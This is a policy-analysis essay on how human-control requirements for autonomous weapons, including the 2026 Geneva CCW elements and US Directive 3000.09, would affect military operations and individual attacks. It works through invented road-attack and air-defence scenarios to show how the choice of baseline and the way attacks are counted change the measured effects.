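# Assessing how human-control requirements affect military operations and individual attacks

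## What a human-control requirement is and what an assessment compares

A human-control requirement obliges people to keep enough knowledge, time and power over a weapon to decide on its use and limit its effects. Governments, lawyers and campaigners have argued about such rules since the early 2010s, mostly with autonomous weapons in mind. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) defines these as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention. A few kinds, such as the warship guns that shoot down incoming missiles, have been in service for decades. Armed forces have mostly kept them to places with few civilians, but Sari (2026), in a working paper, expects better sensors and machine learning to extend autonomous targeting to more kinds of targets and places. The ICRC thinks these limits are already loosening and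 has called for binding rules.

An assessment of how a human-control requirement would change military operations depends on what "control" means, what people are supposed to control, and what situation the assessor compares the requirement with. Two analysts can agree on every fact about a weapon and still disagree about how much the requirement would hinder its use, because one compares it with last year's army and the other with the army expected in 2035.

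### Where the phrase comes from

The British campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy on unmanned aircraft. The government had promised Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control, and the group wanted ministers to specify what that meant. *Killer Robots* called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and set three minimum requirements. First, the operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why a particular object was suggested as a target, the aims of the mission and the effects of the weapon. Second, a person must start the attack by a positive action. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

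Many who adopted the phrase dropped its last two words. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that speakers variously meant control over the weapon, over its critical functions (acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets) or over each attack. These meanings place very different burdens on a state. It could plausibly show control over a weapon once, on a test range, but it would have to exercise control over attacks in combat, every time.

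More labels have appeared since. Delegates in Geneva write of "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and American policy refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment". UNIDIR thought that a precise definition was perhaps unnecessary, since the law of war has long worked with undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering". Undefined terms may be enough for diplomacy, but nobody can measure the effect of a rule without knowing what it requires an operator to do differently.

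### Four readings of control

Soldiers and engineers often sort weapons by a person's place in the "loop" of detecting, selecting and firing. With a person in the loop, the weapon can't fire until someone approves. With a person on the loop, it fires unless someone stops it. With everyone out of the loop, no one can step in after activation. The terms are handy, but they describe only the person's position, not whether that person knows anything useful.

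The strictest reading of human control requires a person to approve each engagement, meaning each use of force by a weapon against one target. Every shot must then wait for a person, and the weapon needs a working radio link at that moment. Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, accepts that this counts as meaningful control but objects that it defeats the purpose of the weapon, because it puts slow and fallible human thinking back into the step where autonomy had removed it. Another objection is that approval may not amount to control. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper by Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36, starts from the premise that someone who presses "fire" on a computer's prompt, without understanding why, has no control in any substantive sense. Automation bias, the tendency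 to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough, is one reason to worry about such approvals.

A looser reading requires only that a person supervise the weapon and be able to stop it. Trabucco opens with an imagined case that shows how hard this can be to distinguish from requiring approval. A Reaper drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle, predicts that they will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds, and sends its operators a request to authorise a strike. With three seconds of good strike conditions left, the operator is still deliberating. The drone fires with one second left and kills six noncombatants. The operator had received what looked like a request for approval, but the drone was set to fire if no one answered. Designers choose whether an unanswered request means "fire" or "hold", perhaps in a single line of a specification, and choosing "fire" moves the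 person from in the loop to on the loop.

Under supervision, much depends on the decision window, the time a person has to approve, refuse or stop an engagement. Trabucco doubts that supervision alone amounts to the "positive action" that Article 36 wanted, and notes that supervisors can't keep pace with a fast machine, let alone a swarm, and lose attention when a weapon waits for hours and nothing happens.

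Under another interpretation, a commander exercises control before activation by setting the area, duration and type of target, then lets the weapon run. Such limits have old precedents. UNIDIR cites the Hague Convention of 1907, which limited how long unanchored sea mines could stay active. UNIDIR also asked what would stop a force from reactivating the weapon at the end of each permitted period, and how anyone could verify that a weapon out of radio contact had stopped.

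Some go further and hold that a commander's prior decision is enough control. British doctrine of 2011, which Article 36 quotes, came close to this. It described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and strikes after a person authorises it, and called it "only a small technical step" to remove the authorisation. On this view, the result would be lawful if the system could be shown to assess the legal principles properly. UNIDIR reports a related argument that sound design and predictable functioning can provide sufficient control without a person in the loop for each decision. Current practice gives this argument some weight. Ship defences against missiles already work this way, and UNIDIR cites the analyst Paul Scharre's remark that large numbers of uncontroversial weapons would fail one set of minimum standards proposed in Geneva in 2014.

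Article 36 replied that no one envisages a weapon for which a person sets no parameters at all, so a rule that required only setting parameters would allow every weapon. Roff and Moyes add that an order from higher command can't replace control at lower levels, and that a weapon may not go from one attack to the next without a human order. They reason that a commander can predict less as the area grows and the time lengthens.

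That reason seems the strongest part of the reply, but it supports the reply in some cases and weakens it in others. A commander who releases a weapon for ninety seconds over open sea may know nearly everything relevant about what it will meet, but one who releases it for six hours over a town knows very little. So whether a prior decision is sufficient is partly an empirical question, which depends on how much the scene can change between the last human look and the strike.

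Ekelhof, whose research on targeting drew on interviews and conversations with over fifty practitioners, thinks most of this debate has the wrong focus. *Autonomous weapons*, a 2018 post on the ICRC's law blog, gives the example of a routine strike by a crewed F-16 on a military compound. Staff at the operational level have already approved the target, estimated the harm to civilians and picked the weapon, a GPS-guided bomb. On a cloudy night with heavy rain, the pilot flies to the zone from which the bomb can reach its coordinates. The computer suggests when to release the bomb, and the pilot presses the switch. The pilot never sees the target, gathers intelligence on it or carries out a legal analysis.

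Ekelhof argues that we should ask whether the organisation has meaningful control, rather than the pilot, because control over targeting is spread across many people and stages. The example in Ekelhof's post favours this argument, since the target is fixed, the attack is planned in advance and little harm to civilians is expected. Ekelhof acknowledges that a pilot's role may be very different when targets appear at short notice. If control is spread out, the effects of a rule on control are too. Such a rule may add staff hours in a planning cell hundreds of kilometres from the weapon, which a study that observes only operators would miss.

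### What the law already demands

Article 36 tied its rule to individual attacks, so the legal meaning of "attack" determines how often the rule applies. The standard definition is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty reproduced in the ICRC's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. Article 49 of the treaty defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", so shooting down an incoming aircraft is an attack, just as bombing a bridge is. The Case Matrix Network's digest of international criminal law adds, citing the ICRC's commentary on the treaty, that an attack is a specific military operation limited in time and place. Neither text gives these limits in minutes or metres.

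Article 57 requires people who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and not launch the attack if they expect that harm to be excessive in relation to the military advantage. If it later becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive, the attacker must cancel or suspend the attack. The attacker must also warn civilians where circumstances permit.

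*Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006) treats the duty to verify a target as one of effort, so an honest mistake need not breach it. But a commander may launch an attack only once convinced, on all the available information, that the target is military. If time has passed since the planning, someone must update the information. Targets that appear suddenly allow a faster analysis using criteria set beforehand, but the fast procedure must still leave room for real precautions. Citing Human Rights Watch, Quéguiner reports that in Iraq in 2003 the estimation of civilian harm usually worked rather well for planned targets but much less well for sudden ones, and that disproportionate bombing often resulted. This is one organisation's account of one campaign and includes no count, but it suggests that lack of time was weakening precautions before anyone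 had to deal with autonomous weapons on a large scale.

Scholars disagree about whether these duties already amount to a human-control requirement. Roff and Moyes infer from article 57 that people must exercise judgement over each attack. Trabucco answers that the law does not explicitly require human control; it requires only that any weapon and its use comply with existing obligations. The organisation Article 36 conceded in 2013 that no existing rule explicitly required meaningful control over every attack, so it wanted a new one.

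The dispute affects which burdens an assessment should attribute to a new human-control rule. Trabucco observes that existing law already requires commanders to gather much of the information on Article 36's list. The hours they spend doing so are part of complying with article 57, and an assessor who attributes them to the new rule will overstate its burden.

### One attack or five

In an invented case, a unit releases a weapon carrying eight small munitions over ten kilometres of road. The weapon has half an hour to detect and strike armoured vehicles. It strikes five, two together near the start of the road and three together beyond a village, and uses seven munitions because two of the vehicles need a second hit.

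Kwik sets out a spectrum of ways to count those attacks, in work summarised by the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague. The following applies that spectrum to the road, with a rule of one human decision per attack.

| What counts as one attack | Attacks on the road | Human decisions under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Each shot | 7 | One before every munition |
| All shots at the same target | 5 | One before every vehicle |
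| A burst at a small group | 2 | One for the pair, one for the three |
| All shots at targets with a shared signature | 1 | One, at release |

If the whole half-hour counts as one attack, the unit meets the rule by pressing a button at the start, and the weapon needs no changes. If each vehicle counts as a separate attack, the weapon has to send back a picture and wait for a decision five times, over a link that must work for the full half-hour. If the enemy jams the link after the second vehicle, the other three escape. But if the fourth "armoured vehicle" is actually a tractor towing pipes, an operator who gets a clear picture in time has a chance to save the driver, which a commander who decided only at release would not have.

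The law narrows the choice without settling it. Article 51 of the Protocol treats a bombardment as indiscriminate if the attacker treats several clearly separated and distinct military objectives in a town or village as one. So the unit could hardly count the vehicles as a single target if they stood in different streets. That prohibition doesn't apply on an empty desert road. SIPRI (2023), the Stockholm peace research institute, records a related disagreement over the phrase "specific military objective". Some read it as allowing a class of targets, while others insist that for autonomous weapons it must mean one particular target. Roff and Moyes admit that how close together the targets must be, and how long an attack may last, are partly open questions. They fear that autonomous weapons will lead people to define "attack" so broadly that one human decision covers a campaign.

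Article 36 accepted that an individual attack may include several target objects, and never held that every target needs its own decision. It objected to a weapon that carries out multiple attacks, each needing timely thought about target, context and effects. By this test, a column of tanks in the desert might be one attack, but the same tanks scattered through a village might be several.

The way attacks are counted also changes the statistics. If each strike is an attack, one of the five was mistaken, the one on the tractor, meaning that the attacker would not have made it knowing the facts. Counting by signature gives a single, partly mistaken attack, which has no obvious place in a table of error rates. It is probably safest to record every engagement separately and group the records into attacks afterwards, using whichever definition the rule adopts.

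### Three baselines

An assessment needs an exact statement of the human-control requirement and a baseline, which is what would happen without the requirement. The requirement's effect is the difference between what happens with it and the baseline. At least three baselines are possible, and the measured effect varies greatly depending on which one is used.

Another invented force has twenty operators, who each fly one armed drone and approve three strikes a day, for a total of sixty. The new rule requires a person to approve every engagement.

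Measured against present practice, the rule is free. The operators already approve every strike, so there are sixty a day before and sixty after.

The next baseline is the unrestricted weapon, which is the same twenty drones with the approval step switched off. The force might then manage sixty-six strikes a day, because six a day currently fail when jamming cuts the link or the operator answers too late. By this measure, the rule would reduce the daily total by six strikes. This comparison isolates the effect of the human step, and it is the one best suited to experiment, since a researcher can run the same scenarios with and without approval.

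Another possible comparison is with the force the state would build without the rule. In that case, the defence ministry might buy two hundred autonomous drones and have the same twenty people look after them. At three strikes per drone, that force would carry out six hundred strikes a day, so the rule appears to reduce the daily total by five hundred and forty.

The same rule causes no military loss compared with the first baseline, because it forbids something the force doesn't yet do, but a significant loss compared with the third, because it rules out the way the force planned to grow. A minister who says that the rule will change nothing and a general who says that it will severely weaken the army may both have calculated the effect correctly, using different baselines.

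The third comparison probably matters most to a state deciding whether to sign a treaty. It is also the least observable, since the alternative force exists only in plans and forecasts, often those of people who want to build it. An assessor can easily bias the comparison by accident. The force of six hundred strikes has had years to adapt to autonomy, while the force under the rule is still assumed to have its original twenty operators. A fairer version would let that force adapt as well, by training more operators, buying links that are harder to jam, or designing weapons that present decisions in a form a person can understand quickly. Present practice also changes. If the ICRC is right that limits are loosening, a rule with no military downside today will have one in five years.

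### Effects on operations and on single attacks

Operational effects are changes in what a force can do across many attacks, such as a change in strikes per day. They also include changes in tempo, reach, staffing, ammunition use and the force's own losses. Attack-level outcomes are the results of a single attack: whether the weapon hits the target, whether someone calls the attack off, whether the attack was a mistake, and what harm comes to civilians and friendly troops.

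It is useful to assess individual attacks and the wider operation separately, because a rule can improve one and worsen the other. Suppose operators refuse the doubtful strikes and approve the clear ones. The share of mistakes among completed attacks falls, so a study of only those attacks will find that the rule succeeded. That study leaves out the lawful targets among the refused strikes. If one of those targets is an enemy gun, it can keep firing and cause losses in the unit it is firing at, but those effects will be recorded elsewhere, if at all.

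It is just as easy to make the reverse error of counting every strike the rule prevents as a loss, when some would have hit a tractor, a decoy or the force's own vehicles. Preventing those strikes saves civilian and friendly lives and avoids wasting ammunition. This benefit can be greater when the baseline force is larger. If 2% of strikes are mistaken, with or without human approval, the force making 600 strikes a day makes 12 mistaken ones, and the force making 60 makes about one. An assessment that counts the 540 lost strikes against the rule must also credit it with preventing about 11 mistaken ones.

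It is hard to tell a good refusal from a bad one, because both go into the log as "called off" and someone has to find out afterwards what the object was. Armed forces often can't do this even for objects they have hit. Ekelhof notes that the assessment after a strike should establish what the attack achieved, but frequently establishes only whether the bomb hit, because the attacker has little access to the area or sight of it. There is usually less reason to investigate a target that nobody struck.

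## The Geneva text of 2026 and what each clause would change

On 4 September 2026, a UN expert group in Geneva adopted by consensus a set of "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons systems. These elements are the most likely source of a rule specific enough to assess. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. The elements are non-binding material for a later agreement, and the group's mandate left open what kind of agreement that would be.

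A week after the adoption, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, described the result at a preparatory meeting. He said that after thirty days of formal meetings over three years, the group had agreed on a definition of the weapons (diplomats call it a characterisation), prohibitions drawn from the law of war, a requirement of control and human judgment, measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life, and provisions on accountability. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the meeting, records his remarks.

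### The draft and the adopted text

The full wording of the control measures used here comes from the *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of 18 December 2025 from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). Negotiators changed a good deal between this draft and the adopted report, which the UN's disarmament office lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026). The December measures can serve as a test rule, as long as nobody presents the results as the effect of the adopted text.

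People who attended the talks have described some of the changes. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final version no longer refers to design and development, to ethical considerations, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes. Panama complained at the preparatory meeting that some practical guidance on applying human judgment and control had also been removed. France listed limits on a system's power to change its own mission parameters among the elements still missing. The clause on those limits was probably cut, but it seems to have stayed in the text until near the end, since Türkiye was still putting its own reading of it on record hours before the adoption.

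The negotiators also disagreed about whether the measures are duties or suggestions. Under the December draft, states "should ensure" control through an open-ended list of measures. In the final week's debate, transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the ICRC held that every measure applies to every autonomous weapon and only the details vary. Canada did not regard the measures as existing or cumulative obligations. Bangladesh feared that expressions such as "can limit" would turn safeguards into options. An assessor would have to test at least two versions of the rule, one in which a force applies every measure every time it releases a weapon, and another in which the commander chooses the measures that suit the attack.

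### Which weapons the rule reaches

Under the December draft, a weapon system is autonomous if it can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person set the target parameters beforehand. On 4 September the chair recorded the group's understanding of the later version of this paragraph. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, he said the definition depends on what a system can do. The group had considered definitions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function but had not adopted them. A gun built to defend a ship would therefore count if it has a mode in which it picks its own targets, even if the crew mostly aims it by hand.

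The chair then explained the expression "specific group of targets", which appears in the same paragraph. It means a group that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. With a category of targets, the system works out which objects to engage, and a weapon used in that way remains within the definition. By implication, a weapon that can engage only targets its users have picked falls outside it.

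This matters in the invented road attack, where a weapon searches for armoured vehicles along ten kilometres of road. If the order is "any armoured vehicle on this road", the weapon selects targets within a class and the rule applies. If officers have watched five particular vehicles on a drone feed and send the weapon after those five, they have chosen a specific group. A weapon that can work either way seems to stay inside the definition, because the chair said that capability also governs the manner of engagement. In practice, the five vehicles may drive under trees between the choice and the strike. The weapon would then have to find them again by their appearance, and may select five others instead.

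The distinction determines how much of a force's activity the rule can affect. Suppose an army makes 1,000 engagements a month, 700 of them with weapons that can strike only targets a person has chosen. The rule can affect at most 300, so an assessor who applies it to all 1,000 will overstate its reach more than threefold. Real figures are scarce. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) notes that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in individual attacks. An assessor would need a force's own logs that record who or what chose each target.

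### From clauses to measurements

The December draft gives no numbers for its limits. The table pairs each measure with a change in behaviour it would plausibly cause and one quantity that could be used to measure that change.

| Measure in the December draft | What a force would do differently | Quantity to record |
|---|---|---|
| A person assesses the legal obligations | An officer judges before release what the weapon's own choice of targets may lead to | Extra staff-minutes per release |
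| Those responsible can anticipate the effects | Staff write a forecast, and hold the weapon back where tests give no basis for one | Share of releases with an outcome inside the forecast |
| Limits on types of target | Technicians take types off the weapon's target list | Share of lawful targets met that were off the list |
| Limits on duration | Commanders release the weapon for shorter periods and look again in between | Minutes from the last human look to each strike |
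| Limits on area | Commanders draw a smaller boundary | Lawful targets lost beyond the boundary |
| Limits on the number of engagements | The weapon stops after a set number and waits for a new order | Engagements per human release |
| No significant change of mission parameters without a person | The weapon asks before it changes its targets, area or time | Requests per mission |
| Timely deactivation | Engineers fit a stop link, a timer or both | Time from the order to stop until the weapon is harmless |

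Only the staff-minutes spent beyond what article 57 already requires are due to the new rule. An exercise could isolate them by having staffs plan the same release with and without the clause. The draft ties the assessment to the effects of the weapon's own identification and selection of targets, so the officer has to know, for instance, how often the sensor mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle. Timing the work won't show whether the officer found this out or merely signed a form. Asking officers afterwards what error rate they had assumed would be a simple check.

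Singapore insisted in the final week that the standard for anticipating effects is prospective and does not demand perfect prediction. Measuring the accuracy of forecasts over many releases fits that standard. If an officer gives a 98% chance, on each of 100 releases, that the weapon will strike nothing civilian, two releases that do are consistent with the forecasts, while ten would suggest that the staff could not anticipate the effects. An assessor must also record how narrow the forecasts are, because a vague forecast is almost always right. For a weapon with eight munitions, "between zero and eight objects struck somewhere on the road" could hardly be wrong. The clause probably has most effect in terrain where nobody has tested the weapon, because the December draft also prohibits use where the effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires.

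The draft's limit on target types would change little, because it restricts the weapons to "military objects" and attacks on civilian objects are already illegal. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a much stricter limit, to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location, and can lose that status quickly. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. A weapon that recognises the bus but not its current use may strike it after the soldiers have left. The stricter limit would also make it harder to use autonomous weapons against an enemy who moves ammunition in ordinary vans. How much harder would depend on the share of vans among the lawful targets,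 which differs from war to war.

The limits on time, area and number have different results on the invented road, though they read as if they were interchangeable. On that road, the weapon strikes two vehicles before the village and three beyond it, including the tractor.

- A boundary drawn at the village spares the tractor and loses two lawful targets.
- A ten-minute limit means three releases to cover the half-hour, with a fresh human look before each. The tractor's driver is safe only if someone sees and recognises the tractor during one of those looks.
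- A cap of two engagements stops the weapon after the first pair. Someone then has to order it on, over a radio link that must still work.

The effect of a cap also depends on how the force counts engagements. A cap of five would let the weapon finish if each vehicle counts as one engagement, but would stop it early if each of the seven munitions does. The chair's suggestions in the final week left out the number of engagements, and Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC asked for it to be restored. An assessment should therefore report the effect of a cap separately from the effects of the other limits. Because the draft sets no thresholds, the duration limit has no single effect, so a researcher can only run the same scenarios at, say, five, ten and thirty minutes and show how the results change.

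The problem with the clause on mission parameters is the word "significantly". According to a United Nations transcript, the chair told delegates on 3 September that his redraft used "material" throughout because terms such as "substantially" were ambiguous. That change is little help to someone who has to design a log. Türkiye offered a more practical reading, in which the clause allows autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a person has already authorised. On this reading, a drone may fly around a jammed area without further approval but may not add trucks to its list of targets. Only attempts to go beyond the authorised parameters, such as adding the trucks, are counted.

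A force can satisfy the deactivation clause either by being able to stop the weapon in time or by building in a mechanism that makes it destroy or disable itself. An officer who wants to stop the road weapon after twelve minutes might do so in seconds over a working link, but would have to wait another eighteen minutes for a thirty-minute timer. The timer works under jamming, so a force that expects jamming might well fit timers. It would then comply with the draft's wording, but its officers would still be unable to stop the weapon when a bus turns onto the road.

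### How continuous the control has to be

None of these measures requires a person to approve each engagement, and several delegations took care to keep such a requirement out. Before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that it understood the references to control and human judgment as not requiring constant direct human control over a weapon at every phase of its use, and as creating no legal standard beyond existing law. This declaration does not bind other states.

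Others shared its position on constant control, however. During the final week, Singapore objected to a proposal to keep people able to give effect to their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Its delegate gave the hypothetical case of air defence against threats that arrive within seconds, and argued that a person would have neither the time nor the mental capacity to intervene meaningfully. Israel disliked the older phrase "human judgment and control" because it suggested ongoing supervision, and welcomed the reversed order, "control and human judgment". The ICRC wanted much stricter rules than any of these states but agreed that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. In its view, people must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack.

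With the word order reversed to "control and human judgment", "human" describes only the judgment, so the control could be a boundary in the software. The United Kingdom argued for roughly this, calling human mechanisms only one facet of the controls that the law may require. Portugal had insisted that control must be inherently human, and Greece accepted the new order only because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. If a boundary set during planning is enough, the rule adds work before the attack and almost none during it. Modelling the Geneva text as a requirement that a person approve every shot would therefore test a stricter rule than the one these states negotiated, and overstate its effect on tempo.

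### The American standard

The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Weapons must complete engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else stop or seek further input. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

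Some of this resembles the Geneva measures on duration and area. But much of the directive applies before a weapon reaches a unit, so assessors could reasonably measure its burden by the time weapons spend in review or the number that officials send back. The Geneva measures would add tasks at each release. The directive also lets the department decide what is "appropriate", so two assessors could test quite different practices and both claim to have tested the American standard.

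The directive's 2023 wording may not be the right baseline for long. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update within 90 days. That deadline fell in September, so an assessor has to establish which version is in force before comparing anything with it. The department can rewrite its own directive, but if the human-judgment clause in the Senate's defence bill became law, only Congress could undo it.

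American diplomats resisted the word "control" in the Geneva talks. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), they told the March 2025 and March 2026 sessions that existing law requires no such standard and that one could unnecessarily restrict legitimate military capabilities. In March 2026 they offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Good faith is a state of mind, so it is hard to see what a log could record about it. Six months later the United States joined the consensus on "control and human judgment" and praised those paragraphs as a critical advance, though its position had probably changed less than the wording.

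### Whether existing law is enough

Russia argued most bluntly against new rules at the preparatory meeting. Its delegate said that international law already applies in full to these weapons and that nobody has offered convincing reasons for further restrictions. The delegate also said that states should choose their own forms of human control and that autonomous weapons may reduce harm. India worried about research and about states in different security conditions, and wanted more time to deliberate. Türkiye opposed treating the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument.

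Much of this is a fear of losing flexibility. That fear can be tested by asking which lawful attacks a given clause would have prevented and what the force would have lost as a result. Singapore's air-defence case is the most concrete answer in the debate, but it is an argument against a requirement for continuous intervention, which the December measures do not include. A limit on area or duration would hardly affect a gun that defends one ship for ten minutes. Neither Russia nor India quantified what it expected to lose.

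The ICRC maintains that the measures reflect how militaries already use all weapons, including autonomous ones. If so, the measures should add almost no burden to current operations. The American warning about restricted capabilities need not contradict this, because it may concern weapons not yet in use. An assessment could at least require both sides to state the baseline they are using.

The case for binding rules rests partly on gaps in the adopted elements. The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It finds it hard to envisage realistic combat in which these weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful harm to civilians or to wounded or surrendering fighters, and it warns that police forces and criminals could also acquire them. This is a considered legal and humanitarian judgement, but the ICRC does not support it with a trial of how often sensors miss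 a surrender. The ban would change more than any measure in the table. The number of people whom autonomous weapons select and attack would have to fall to zero, and an assessor would need to find out what the force used against people instead.

Austria also argued that without common rules, each state's army will follow its own interpretation of the law. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Stop Killer Robots, Amnesty International argued that constraints should come before armed forces build their practice around these weapons.

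### What the Review Conference decided

By September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, including 70 of the 128 parties to the CCW. Campaigners wanted the treaty's five-yearly Review Conference to give negotiators one year to write a protocol. The conference met from 16 November 2026 until the early hours of the 21st and agreed on a weaker mandate. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the parties gave the expert group two years to elaborate an instrument and recommend its legal form, which need not be a binding protocol.

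Some delegations refused the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop", according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, as cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. RTS also reported that most countries supported a binding agreement and that the United States and Russia opposed one. The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to a General Assembly committee resolution in which 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument.

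Whether the instrument is legally binding matters for operations because a clause changes them only as far as forces follow it. Suppose a limit on area would prevent ten strikes in every hundred, four of them mistaken. If forces followed a voluntary version half the time, at random, it would prevent five strikes, two of them mistaken. But commanders would tend to set the limit aside when it seemed likely to hamper operations most, perhaps in a fast-moving battle near a town, where mistakes might also be most frequent. A trial in which every participant obeys the clause comes closer to measuring the effect of a binding rule that armies enforce. An assessor who applies its results to a voluntary text needs a separate estimate of when commanders would comply.

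## Air defence and a minimum decision time

The Geneva draft sets no minimum time for a human decision. In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed that Congress require a human decision window of at least five seconds before an autonomous lethal engagement. A numerical minimum is much easier to test than the Geneva clauses. Air defence is probably the hardest case for such a rule, since a fast missile may leave a crew only seconds, and air-defence crews have worked with automatic firing modes for decades.

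### Five seconds, with exceptions

The group worries that automation bias and the speed of the machine will reduce human supervision to rubber-stamping. A guaranteed interval would give operators a chance to look at the target and refuse. The group concedes that time alone isn't enough, so it also asks for better training, displays that show the basis for a recommendation, and certification of AI systems before the military buys them. It also wants human approval to be the default, so that anyone who wanted full autonomy would have to justify it.

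The proposal has two exceptions. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. The rule also would not cover defensive systems that can't tolerate any delay, much as Directive 3000.09 already exempts supervised defences of this kind from its senior review.

The exception for defensive systems is hard to reconcile with the group's own evidence. Its main historical example is Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, whose crews shot down two friendly aircraft in the Iraq war of 2003. A defence against ballistic missiles would almost certainly count as time-critical, so the rule would have changed nothing for those crews. It would apply instead to weapons such as drones that search for vehicles, which may have minutes to spare. The five-second minimum would hardly hinder such a drone, but if the enemy jammed its radio link, it couldn't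 fire unless a commander had waived the rule.

Little evidence supports the choice of five seconds. According to the group, people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven. It cites a laboratory study of how long drivers of automated cars take to understand the traffic around them, and a Canadian report on aids for telling friend from foe. A driver looks up at a familiar kind of scene, but a Patriot operator has to work out whether the computer has mislabelled a symbol, which may well take longer. The group calls five seconds a conservative floor, but this minimum is too short if, as the group also writes, the difference between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless when an engagement allows ten seconds or less.

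An assessor would also have to decide whether the clock starts at the radar's first detection, the computer's "hostile" label or the request on the operator's screen. It is unclear whether an operator who is sure after two seconds must wait for the other three. The group describes the rule as making weapons semi-autonomous, which implies that a weapon does not fire if nobody responds. But a "decision window" could also be a countdown to firing, like the one on Trabucco's imagined Reaper.

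### How many targets fit into the time

A simple model gives the time a crew has for its decisions:

time available = (detection distance − last useful intercept distance) / closing speed − machine processing time

The last useful intercept distance is the closest an incoming missile can get and still be shot down in time to protect what the crew is defending. In a hypothetical case, the missile is detected 18 km before that point, and the system takes 10 seconds to track and classify it. At 300 metres per second, the missile covers the 18 km in 60 seconds, which leaves the crew 50 seconds to decide. At 900 metres per second, it takes 20 seconds, which leaves them 10. Tripling the speed cuts the decision time by four-fifths because the processing time stays the same.

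Suppose six missiles arrive together and an operator needs five seconds for each. The table assumes that the crew has enough interceptors.

| How the crew approves | Six missiles at 300 m/s (50 s) | Six missiles at 900 m/s (10 s) |
|---|---|---|
| One operator, target by target | All six, 20 s to spare | Two |
| Two operators | All six, 35 s to spare | Four |
| Three operators | All six, 40 s to spare | All six, nothing to spare |
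| One five-second approval for the whole group | All six, 45 s to spare | All six, 5 s to spare |
| Defended zone approved in advance | All six, no decision needed | All six, no decision needed |

Extra operators help only if they can divide the missiles between them without losing time. Halving the processing time would let a single operator approve only one more of the six fast missiles, while a radar that doubled the usable distance to 36 km would let the operator approve all six.

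Approving a zone in advance removes the limit, but the commander then decides before there is any particular target to look at. A single approval for the whole group is a compromise. Whether it is legal under a rule of one decision per attack depends on whether the six missiles count as one attack, the same question that came up with the vehicles on the road.

If missiles arrive in a stream, an operator can keep up indefinitely as long as they appear at least five seconds apart. If the fast missiles appear every three seconds, the operator falls two seconds further behind with each one, and the fourth approval comes a second too late. The formula also overstates what an operator can do, because it leaves out the interceptor's flight time. If the interceptor takes six seconds to reach its target, the ten seconds available for the fast missiles leave only four seconds to decide, and a five-second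 rule would prevent even a single shot.

### Choosing the mode beforehand

Crews have so little time per target that they make much of their decision before anything appears on the screen, when they choose a firing mode. Patriot has two modes: semi-automatic, in which it fires only after an operator authorises it, and automatic, in which it fires unless an operator stops it (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Army air defences for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates much lower, in busier air, where it is easier to mistake one object for another. Its automatic mode is also mostly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement.

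Warship crews face similar choices. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) says that Aegis, a combat system on American warships, can automate everything from tracking a target to firing at it. Phalanx is a close-range system that serves as a ship's last line of defence. Americans for Responsible Innovation says both systems can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a person firing each shot. In this mode, the crew exercises control mainly by setting the conditions and deciding when to switch the mode on.

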